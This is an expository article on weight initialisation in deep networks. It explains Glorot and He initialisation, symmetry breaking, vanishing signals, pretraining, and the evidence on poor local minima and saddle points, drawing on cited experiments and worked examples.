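# Weight initialisation in deep networks: Glorot's scheme, unsupervised pretraining and the avoidance of poor minima

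## How training starts and where it can end

Weight initialisation is the choice of a neural network's weights before a given phase of training begins. The weights are the adjustable numbers with which a network turns an input into an output. Training changes them in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so the weights for the first step must be chosen beforehand. Since the 1980s, the usual choice has been small random numbers. In 2010, two papers from the University of Montreal made the choice look much more important. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, linked part of the difficulty of training deep networks (those with many layers) to the size of the random starting weights, and proposed a rule for setting it that is now called Glorot or Xavier initialisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010),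 in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, studied unsupervised pretraining, in which the network first trains on inputs without labels and then uses the resulting weights as the starting point for training on labelled examples. Both papers suggested that deep networks that start from ordinary random weights tend to finish training in poor minima.

### A network and its training

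A layered network passes numbers upwards through rows of simple units. In the version that *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made famous, unit $j$ multiplies each output $y_i$ from the units below it by a weight $w_{ji}$, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It applies an activation function $f$ to the total $x_j$ to get its own output $y_j$. The bottom layer holds the input (the pixels of an image, say), the top layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden".

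The activation function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. Three choices matter here. The logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, is an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1 and is centred on zero. The rectifier, or ReLU, outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged.

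Training a network requires a single number, the loss, that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of squared differences; Glorot and Bengio used the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight. The gradient $g$ is the list of slopes in all those directions. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon g$, where the constant $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the weights oscillate.

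Backpropagation is the method for computing the gradient, and it takes two passes. The forward pass works out every unit's output. The backward pass gives every unit an error signal $\delta$, the slope of the loss with respect to that unit's total input, starting at the top and working down. For a hidden unit,

$$\delta_j = f'(x_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k ,$$

where $k$ runs over the units that $j$ feeds. The slope for the weight from $i$ to $j$ is then $\delta_j y_i$. So the error signal travels down through the same weights that carried the signal up, and each layer also multiplies it by the slope of the activation function. Most of what can go wrong with a set of starting weights follows from this.

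In practice, training on a large dataset uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, instead of computing it over the whole training set. The number of examples in a mini-batch is the batch size. Glorot and Bengio used ten, and Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives 32 or 256 as typical. Because the estimate is noisy, the path of training depends on the order of the examples as well as the starting weights, both of which are usually fixed by a single number called the seed.

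Several additions to the basic training procedure are standard. With momentum, each update follows a running average of past gradients, so steps grow larger where those gradients agree. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or rotated images, with the same labels.

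Training error is a network's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on examples kept aside. In an example from Birchfield, a network trained on twelve noisy images to tell plus signs from circles classified all twelve correctly, but only 72.7% of 150 images it had never seen. Test accuracy rose to 95.3% with augmentation and to 84.0% with weight decay, while training accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases. Many settings of the weights can therefore fit the same training data perfectly and still differ a good deal in generalisation, which is how well a network does on data it was not trained on.

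### Valleys, ridges and flat ground

For a network with one weight, the loss can be drawn as a curve, and training is like a ball creeping downhill without gathering speed. The bottom of each valley is a local minimum, and the lowest is the global minimum (several may tie). A plateau is a long, nearly level stretch where the ball moves so slowly that it may seem to have stopped at a minimum. A ball that starts anywhere between two neighbouring crests ends at the same minimum, and that stretch is the minimum's basin of attraction. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe a ball on the ridge of a gable roof, where a tiny displacement determines which side it rolls down. A saddle point, which requires at least two weights, is like a mountain pass, level at the centre, with the ground rising in some directions and falling in others.

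The picture is useful but misleading in two ways. First, it leaves out the training procedure, when a basin depends on both the procedure and the landscape. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) give an early example in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They trained small networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two runs got stuck in the same local minimum, with two of the four cases right and an output of 0.5 on the others. Further training at a learning rate of 0.25 only made the weights larger, but at 0.5 or above the network escaped.

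Second, movement along a line can only get past a crest by going over it, but real networks can move in many directions. Rumelhart and colleagues argued in 1986 that extra connections open paths around the barriers. They had met poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Birchfield's trials on a toy problem, separating a disk of points from the ring around it, are consistent with this. With three hidden units, accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 100% over five seeds, while with four, every seed reached 100%. Five seeds on a toy problem are weak evidence, but they suggest that the random seed matters most when a network has little spare capacity.

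### Why the weights cannot all start equal

If two hidden units in the same layer start with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they compute the same output for every input. They also have the same slope and the same sum in the formula for $\delta_j$, so they get the same error signal, and every weight of one changes by exactly as much as its counterpart in the other. The units are therefore still identical after the step, and they stay identical after every later step. A layer of a thousand such units can never do more than one unit could. Rumelhart and colleagues described this problem in their 1985 report under the name "symmetry breaking", and their solution was to start with small random weights.

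Starting with every weight at zero is worse. A hidden unit's error signal is a sum over its outgoing weights, so if those are zero, no signal reaches the layers below, as *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) points out. With tanh or rectifier units and zero biases, the hidden outputs are also zero, so the outgoing weights get no gradient either and only the output layer's biases can change. Birchfield tried this on the disk and ring with four hidden units. After 3,000 passes through the data, accuracy was still 50.0%, no better than chance, whereas a network with random starting weights reached 100.0%.

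This problem still occurs. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, ran into it while widening language models halfway through training. Duplicating the existing units lets the wider model compute exactly what the narrower one did, but the copied models recovered more slowly and ended with a higher loss than models whose new weights were random or partly zero. The copies were getting the same gradients as the originals, and neither AdamW (a variant of Adam) nor Muon (a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices at once) made them diverge. The fix was to keep the optimiser's running averages for the original units and reset them for the copies, so that the two were updated differently.

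The symmetry argument applies only while features are exactly identical. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, confirmed that a complete lack of diversity harms training, but found that a little noise is enough to fix this, even the tiny run-to-run differences in ordinary calculations on graphics processors. They also built a deep network with identical features at the start and almost all of its weights at zero, and it trained to the same accuracy as its conventionally initialised counterpart. Symmetry therefore rules out only a very small set of starting points and gives no reason to prefer one random start over another.

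### Weights that are too small or too large

The size of the initial weights also matters, because each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by roughly the number of inputs per unit times the variance of the weights, and these factors compound over many layers. Birchfield passed random data through twenty tanh layers, drawing all the weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 256 units per layer, the variance of the signal fell to about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. With 16 units, it fell to about $8 \times 10^{-28}$, which is effectively zero.

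Fleuret's course slides, *Parameter initialization*, demonstrate the opposite failure. In four linear layers of modest width, weights with a standard deviation of 1 increased the variance from about 1 to 5, 268, 22,856 and finally 588,038. Dividing each layer's weights by the square root of its number of inputs kept the variance between 1.0 and 1.3 in every layer.

Sigmoid and tanh units cannot explode like this, because their outputs are bounded. Instead, large totals saturate them, pushing them onto the flat ends of their curves, where a change in the input hardly changes the output. This weakens the error signal in the backward pass, which is multiplied by the slope and the weights at every layer. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is $y(1-y)$, which is never more than a quarter, so the slopes of ten such layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least about a million, before counting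 the effect of the weights. In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues considered the vanishing slope an advantage, because it causes little change to units that are already nearly on or off and so, they believed, makes learning more stable. That was a reasonable view for their shallow networks, but in a deep network the vanishing slope can mean that the lower layers hardly learn at all. Glorot initialisation sets the weight variance to keep these products of slopes and weights near one.

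A "random start" therefore involves two choices, the distribution to draw from and the particular draw. Stein and Raidl argue that the distribution matters more than the exact values. That is plausible given the numbers above, but the two can easily vary independently, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

### The trouble before 2006

The optimism of 1986 about local minima rested on small networks, and experience with deeper ones was discouraging. According to Erhan and colleagues, researchers frequently saw deep networks generalise badly from random starts but rarely reported it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, were an exception and did well on handwritten digits. Interest in neural networks fell during the 1990s, which the survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) attributes to the difficulty of training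 many layers and to competition from support vector machines, classifiers with a firmer mathematical basis. The breakthrough came in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group trained deep networks by pretraining them one layer at a time. Researchers found only later, as *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) recounts, that random weights of the right size could make training work without pretraining, and that rectifiers helped further. The first successful remedy was a change of starting weights, and this probably encouraged the view that the old starting weights had been leading networks to poor solutions.

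### The claim, taken apart

Erhan and colleagues developed the supposition most fully. They imagined the space of weights divided into basins of attraction, with a random start landing in basin $k$ with probability $r_k$ and a pretrained start with a different probability $\pi_k$. They meant this as an illustration, since nobody can compute these probabilities for a real network. But it shows that four premises must all be true before one can say that an initialisation scheme steers networks away from poor minima.

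1. Minima differ in quality. If every basin led to an equally good network, it would not matter where training began. Erhan and colleagues held that minima differ in how well they generalise, though one could also mean that some have a higher training loss.

2. The start decides which minimum training reaches. For Erhan and colleagues the starting point specifies which of the very many minima are open to the network. The order of the examples is a rival influence, as they recognised, and so is the learning rate.

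3. These schemes start training in better places. Erhan and colleagues argued this for pretraining. Glorot and Bengio suggested something similar about the size of random weights, writing that classical networks with standard starts converge more slowly and "apparently towards ultimately poorer local minima". The "apparently" matters. They were reading curves of test error, and a curve that levels off too high may show a poor minimum or merely a plateau.

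4. Later training does not undo the effect. The mechanism that Erhan and colleagues proposed is that weights grow as training proceeds, which makes the network more nonlinear and the landscape around it more rugged. Early on, a small disturbance can move the network into a neighbouring basin. Later the same disturbance is unlikely to get it out.

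## What makes a minimum poor

People use "poor minimum" for three largely unrelated problems, so the claim that minima differ in quality depends on which of them "quality" refers to.

One kind of poor minimum is a high-loss minimum, where training stops while the network still gets many of its own training examples wrong. This happened in the exclusive-or runs that got stuck with two of four answers right. The training loss alone reveals the problem, and a better training procedure might fix it.

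Another kind of poor minimum is a bad global minimum, where the network fits all its training examples but does poorly on new examples of the same kind. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks on purpose. Two copies of one image classifier reached 100% training accuracy, but one got 84.8% of the test images right and the other 56.0%. Only a test set can reveal the problem, and lowering the training loss can't fix it because the loss is already about as low as it can go.

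A network can also do well on the test set but badly on inputs that the test set does not cover. Suppose that two digit classifiers are equally accurate on upright digits, but one fails when the digits are tilted. The difference would not show in the training loss or the test score, so someone would have to think of testing tilted digits to find it.

### Stopping without reaching a minimum

Erhan and colleagues used "apparent local minimum" to mean the solution reached at the end of training, when stochastic gradient descent seems unable to make further noticeable progress. The term does not imply that a true local minimum is nearby, because a tiny ravine that gradient descent cannot follow might lead from that point to a much better solution.

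Determining the shape of the loss around a critical point, where the gradient is zero, requires knowing how the loss curves in every direction. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, contains this information, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point. If none are negative but some are zero, the eigenvalues don't determine which it is. This check takes a lot of computation for large networks, because the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries.

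Erhan and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks back and forth along seven random gradient directions and measured the training loss. It rose on both sides, roughly like a parabola, as it would around a true minimum. But seven directions are very few in a space with one dimension per weight, and a single downhill direction among the others would make the point a saddle. They acknowledged that the full set of curvatures would give a more definite answer.

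### A dead unit and a saddle

One rectifier unit is enough to create a high-loss minimum. Let its output be $\max(0, w)$ and the target be 1, so that the loss is

$$L(w) = (\max(0, w) - 1)^2 .$$

If $w$ starts at 0.5, the slope is $2(0.5 - 1) = -1$, so gradient descent increases $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the loss goes to zero. If $w$ starts at $-0.5$, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Small changes in $w$ affect neither, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. Practitioners call such a unit "dead". No nearby point has a lower loss, so $w = -0.5$ is a local minimum by the usual definition, as is every other negative value.

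If a network sums the outputs of $k$ such units, each with its own weight, one weight that starts positive is enough for gradient descent with small steps to bring the sum to 1. If each weight is independently equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that every unit starts dead is $1/2^k$, which is one half for a single unit and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The region where every unit is dead exists for any $k$, but a random start is less likely to land in it as $k$ grows. Whether bad minima exist and whether training ends in them are therefore separate questions, and some results below that seem to conflict are answers to different questions.

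A unit trained on real data is dead only if its total input is negative for every training example, which is less likely. But a unit that is inactive on only some examples can still get stuck. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves this for one unit and two training examples, both with positive targets, whose inputs point in partly opposite directions. If the unit starts out active on only the second example, only that example produces a gradient. Fitting it moves the weights further from the first input, so the unit stays inactive on the first example and never fits it, even though there are weights that fit both.

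A saddle point can look just like a minimum from the training curve. Take a network with two layers of one linear unit each and weights $a$ and $b$, an input of 1 and a target of 1. Its loss is

$$L(a, b) = (ab - 1)^2 ,$$

with slopes $2b(ab - 1)$ and $2a(ab - 1)$. Both slopes are zero at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is 1. If the two weights move away from zero together, the loss falls, and if they move in opposite directions, it rises. The origin is therefore a saddle, with curvatures of $-2$ and $+2$.

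Suppose training starts at $a = b = 0.001$ with a learning rate of 0.01. At first, each step multiplies both weights by only 1.02, so they take about 230 steps to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.98. The loss then falls to 0.01 in about another 170 steps. Someone who stopped after 200 steps would report that the network was stuck at a loss of 1.

A third layer makes this much worse. Every second derivative of the loss $(abc - 1)^2$ is zero at the origin, so the loss has no curvature there. If each weight starts at 0.001, the weights take nearly 50,000 steps to reach 0.1. The origin is still not a minimum, but a test based only on curvature could not show that.

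### Reasons to expect few high-loss minima

At a local minimum, the loss does not fall in any direction. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each of $N$ directions, independently of the others, it would curve up in all of them at only one critical point in $2^N$. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses this intuition to argue that saddle points are the main obstacle in large networks. The curvatures are not independent, so the argument relies on results from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions, which are randomly generated smooth landscapes. In high dimensions, almost all the critical points of such a function with a loss well above the global minimum are saddles, and the share of downhill directions increases with the loss. Nearly all the local minima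 have a loss close to the lowest possible.

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the loss of a neural network behaves like a random function. They searched for critical points of networks on shrunken images of digits and objects, using Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of downhill directions. This supports the theory qualitatively, but the networks were small, and the search finds only critical points near where it starts.

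Their experiment on a deeper network bears more directly on the 2010 claims. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with seven hidden layers. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that takes larger steps where the curvature is small, whether positive or negative, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. The stall at 1.0 was an apparent local minimum in exactly the sense of Erhan and colleagues, yet the error could still be reduced from there. Yoshua Bengio co-authored this paper and both 2010 papers.

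Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive a similar picture from the network's own equations. The output of a rectifier network is a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, if every unit on it is active. With enough simplification, the loss has the form of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Known theorems then imply that the local minima of a large network lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and that the number outside that band shrinks exponentially with the network's size.

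The simplifications are drastic. Every path gets its own independent input, although in a real network one pixel feeds many paths. Whether a path is active is random and unrelated to the input. The weights are highly redundant, their distinct values are spread evenly over the network, and the sum of their squares is fixed. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out the more serious problem that the simplified loss no longer depends on the target outputs, so it would be the same whatever the network had to learn. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the approach beyond rectifiers but still described its assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces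 of neural networks* (2023), later researchers stopped deriving explicit links to networks and used spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

Choromanska and colleagues' experiments do not depend on that derivation, and they hold up better. They trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images of digits. The final test losses became more alike as the networks grew, even after rescaling. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. A slightly lower training loss is therefore a weak guide to generalisation in a large network, which is one more reason to distinguish minima with high training loss from global minima that generalise poorly.

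Kawaguchi's main theorem needs no such simplification, but it covers only linear networks. With squared loss and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network is a global minimum, whatever its depth and layer widths. All other critical points are saddles. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of downward curvature, as the origin does for $(ab - 1)^2$. Deeper networks can also have saddles with no such direction, like the origin for $(abc - 1)^2$. These saddles can make training very slow, even though there are no poor minima.

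Kawaguchi extended the theorem to rectifier networks by assuming that each path is active at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. This assumption rules out the failure in the one-unit example, where the unit is inactive because its weight is negative. The extension therefore gives little evidence about whether real rectifier networks have bad minima.

### Bad minima in rectifier networks

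Deep networks do have sub-optimal local minima. *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2017) already treated their existence as known and examined when they become improbable, and *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) lists several earlier proofs that used specially constructed datasets. Later work gives a better idea of how ordinary the circumstances in which they occur can be.

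A dead unit is on the flat half of the rectifier, but poor minima can also occur on the other half, where the output equals the input. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) construct such minima for networks of any depth. If the biases are so large that every unit is active on every training example, a deep rectifier network computes a linear function of its training data, and small changes to the weights keep it linear. A network that copies the best linear classifier is therefore at a local minimum, even if other weights would give a much lower loss.

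A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached a loss of 1.57. A deep network that started as a copy of this classifier went from a loss of 1.5702 to 1.5699 and stayed there, while the same kind of network with the default random start went from 4.60 to 0.006. Two more networks, one started with 20 added to every bias and the other with biases drawn between −50 and 50, ended at 2.33 and 2.32. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so these two had learned nothing useful. The smallest curvature at their end points was zero or barely above it, so these points may be plateaus rather than true minima.

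Goldblum and colleagues concluded that networks avoid poor minima because researchers have refined initialisations and optimisers over time. The experiments show that initialisation can determine whether training succeeds. However, they used biases of a size nobody would choose in practice, so they are weak evidence about the difference between sensible random starts.

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) showed that ordinary random starts can fail too. In its set-up, a "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher", a sum of $k$ rectifier units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is an exact average over all possible inputs, so the training and test losses are equal and the student cannot overfit.

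They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each size, using Glorot initialisation. When the student had as many units as the teacher, 0.3% of runs ended in a bad local minimum with 6 units, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. For each end point, they used a computer calculation with guaranteed precision to bound the gradient, the smallest curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. Together, these bounds prove that a true local minimum lies very close to the end point.

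These minima are bad in the sense that a perfect solution exists, but they are not very bad. With 20 units, their average loss was 0.033, about a hundredth of the 3.4 or so that a student would get by always giving the teacher's average output.

Spare units made a large difference. A student with 20 units and a teacher with 19 still produced bad minima in 49.1% of runs, but Safran and Shamir found none when the student had at least two extra units, for sizes up to 20. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explained the pattern. At a bad minimum, some student units point away from the teacher units that they should match. The other units adjust to compensate for the error, and this cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the stray units round. Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 units:

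| Student units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Adding one unit eliminates the minima with a single stray unit, but some minima with two or more remain. The 99.6% also depends on the training procedure. In a separate comparison of optimisers by Huang and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum in 77.5% of runs with 19 units, and in 99.5% when it also trained the output weights. With 17 units, about 13% of runs succeeded whether or not the output weights were trained.

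Bad minima can persist however wide the network is. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that, for one teacher with two inputs and three units, every student with three or more units has a bad local minimum. They started from a bad minimum with three units and split one unit into several that point the same way, so the extra units add nothing.

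Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that adding a skip connection, here a trainable linear path straight from the input to the output, can succeed where width fails. If the teacher and student both have this connection, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its units' weight vectors lie in a plane, then a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad local minimum with non-negative output weights. The theorems cover which minima exist, but not how often gradient descent would end in one.

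These teacher–student results are precise, but they cover only networks with a single hidden layer and artificial data. For deep networks, the evidence that ordinary initialisations rarely lead to high-loss minima is mostly experimental. Most plausibly, such minima exist at every width, but training seldom ends in a seriously bad one when the network has spare capacity and sensible initial weights.

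### Which problem the 2010 papers had found

The two papers from Montreal probably used similar words for different problems. Erhan and colleagues mainly found evidence of poor generalisation. They compared 400 networks from random starts with 400 from pretrained ones, and at the same training loss, the pretrained networks had the lower test loss. They also narrowed the top hidden layer to 20 units, to make it harder for that layer alone to fit the training data, and trained without early stopping. The pretrained networks then finished with a higher training error and a lower test error. If random starts had been leading to high-loss minima, the randomly initialised networks should have had the higher training error. Of the three descriptions, "bad global minimum" is the closest to what they found, though it is slightly too strong because the networks need not have fitted their training data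 perfectly.

Some of Erhan and colleagues' results point to trouble with training itself. With one hidden layer, pretraining led to a lower training loss, and with five, networks without pretraining failed to converge. But the saddle examples show how a deep network could stall without reaching a minimum, so failure to converge is not evidence of one. They also inferred that greater depth makes poor apparent local minima more likely, but they based this on the spread of test errors across seeds. That spread does not show whether the networks with high test errors failed to fit the training data or fitted it but generalised poorly.

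Glorot and Bengio's evidence concerned training more directly. On a fixed dataset, high test error can come from either a high-loss minimum or poor generalisation. But one of their tasks used synthetic images with a practically unlimited supply of new examples, so overfitting was hardly possible and a high test error meant that the network had not learned the task. The cause could still have been either a minimum or a plateau, but given the later results of Dauphin and colleagues, slow progress past a saddle seems more likely.

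Neither paper tested whether networks with equal test scores behave differently on other kinds of input, so neither is evidence that a choice of starting weights prevents such differences.

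## Glorot initialisation and its successors

If the deep networks of 2010 were mostly stalling, better starting weights should mainly make training faster and more reliable. Glorot and Bengio's rule sets the size of the random weights so that signals passing forward through the layers and error signals passing backward both keep roughly the same strength.

### Deriving the rule

Glorot and Bengio considered a tanh network before training. If the weights are small, every unit's total input is close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. Each unit then outputs a value close to its total input, and the network behaves like a stack of linear layers. They also assumed that the weights are independent with mean zero, and that the inputs all have the same variance.

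A unit with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs adds up $n_{\text{in}}$ products of a weight and a signal. If the signals also average zero, each product has variance $\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The variances add, so the unit's total has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = n_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by $n_{\text{in}}\mathrm{Var}(W)$. The variance stays constant from layer to layer only if this factor is 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ must equal $1/n_{\text{in}}$.

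The backward pass gives a similar condition. A unit's error signal is a weighted sum of the error signals of the $n_{\text{out}}$ units it feeds, and the slope of tanh contributes a factor of about 1. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the error signal by $n_{\text{out}}\mathrm{Var}(W)$, so keeping that variance steady requires $\mathrm{Var}(W) = 1/n_{\text{out}}$.

Unless the two layers have the same width, no variance meets both conditions. Glorot and Bengio's compromise was

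$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}} .$$

Glorot and Bengio drew the weights from a uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$, which has variance $a^2/3$. Setting this equal to the target variance of $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ gives $a = \sqrt{6/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})}$. A normal distribution with the same variance would also fit the derivation.

For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 1,000 hidden units, the bound is $\sqrt{6/1784} = 0.058$. The layer multiplies the signal's variance by about 0.88 in the forward pass and the error signal's variance by about 1.12 in the backward pass. Under Glorot's compromise these two factors always add up to 2, so they deviate from the target value of 1 by the same amount in opposite directions.

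The usual rule before 2010 was to draw weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For the same layer, this gives a similar bound of 0.036. The variance of these weights is $1/(3n)$, so $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W) = 1/3$ whatever the width. After five equal layers, the signal has $1/243$ of its original variance, and after ten it has $1/59{,}049$. The error signal shrinks at the same rate as it propagates backward.

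### The 2010 experiments

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), a set of small greyscale images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, and Shapeset (synthetic images in unlimited supply). Each Shapeset image contained one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses, and the network had to identify which of nine combinations of shapes it contained. Besides the sigmoid and tanh, they tried the softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which resembles tanh but flattens out more slowly. They chose the learning rate separately for each kind of network.

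With sigmoid units, the top hidden layer saturated almost immediately, with its outputs near 0. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 passes through the data, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the output layer learns quickly through its biases, while the signals from the random layers below are still useless. Training therefore suppresses those signals by pushing the top hidden layer's outputs towards zero. The sigmoid curve is flat there, so the layers below stop learning, whereas tanh is steepest at zero and still lets error signals through.

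Glorot and Bengio also measured how a tanh layer transforms small changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes for this transformation, and its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The average singular value was about 0.8 with the new rule and 0.5 with the old one. The new rule sets the average *square* of the singular values to 1, and their plain average is lower because they vary. For a large square matrix of independent random weights, random matrix theory predicts averages of 0.85 and 0.49, so treating tanh as linear was quite accurate at the start of training.

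Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find that the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer under the old rule, even though the error signals shrank on the way down. This happens because a weight's gradient is the product of the error signal above it and the input signal below it. Lower layers have weak error signals but strong inputs, upper layers have the opposite, and the two effects cancel. As training went on, however, the gradients in the lower layers grew larger than those in the upper layers, especially with the old rule. A single learning rate cannot suit layers whose gradients differ a lot in size, which is a plausible reason for slow training.

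These were the final test errors with five hidden layers:

| Units and starting rule | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, old rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, Glorot's rule | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, old rule | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, Glorot's rule | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.80% | 68.13% |
| Sigmoid, old rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |

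### Better minima or better training?

The biggest improvement was on Shapeset, where the test error of tanh networks fell by more than 11 percentage points. Overfitting was hardly possible there, so the old initialisation must have led either to worse minima or to slower training.

Two other results support slow training as the explanation. Softsign networks reached 16.27% test error with the old initialisation, almost as good as tanh networks with the new one. Networks could therefore train well from weights of the old size, although changing the activation function also changes the loss landscape. Glorot and Bengio also tried setting a separate learning rate for each weight, based on estimates of the curvature or of how much the gradient varied. This improved tanh networks with the old initialisation, but not enough to match the new one. Part of the problem was therefore probably that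 the step sizes did not suit the loss landscape, which a better training procedure could partly correct.

The other datasets provide weaker evidence. On MNIST, tanh networks misclassified 12 fewer images out of 10,000 with the new rule, which could easily be chance, and softsign networks did slightly worse. The gains of two to three points on CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet images are more substantial, but because only test errors are available, they could reflect either better training or better generalisation. Glorot and Bengio's abstract claimed "substantially faster convergence", and the evidence supports that much better than it supports the remark about poorer local minima.

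The derivation also describes the network only before the first training step. After that, the weights are no longer independent of the signals that pass through them, and units move out of the linear part of the activation function. In the experiments with the old rule, error signals at first weakened as they travelled down through the layers, but this pattern reversed soon after training began. The old rule also made tanh layers saturate one after another from the bottom up, which Glorot and Bengio could not explain.

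### Rectifiers and He initialisation

Rectifiers break the near-linear assumption even at initialisation. However small the weights are, a rectifier outputs zero for half of its summed inputs if these are spread evenly around zero. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) redid the derivation to account for this.

The outputs of a rectifier don't average zero, so the variance of the next layer's total depends on their mean square, $E[y^2]$. If the total $x$ is symmetric around zero, the rectifier removes exactly half of its mean square, so $E[y^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Going up one layer therefore gives

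$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{\text{next}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}(x),$$

and the signal stays steady if $\mathrm{Var}(W) = 2/n_{\text{in}}$. This is He initialisation. The backward pass gives the same factor of one half, because the slope of a rectifier is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and leads to $2/n_{\text{out}}$.

He and colleagues saw no need for a compromise between the forward and backward conditions. If every layer meets the forward condition, the mismatches in the backward pass largely cancel from one layer to the next, leaving a ratio of the widths at the two ends of the network. This ratio doesn't grow or shrink exponentially with depth. Meeting either condition worked for all the networks in their paper.

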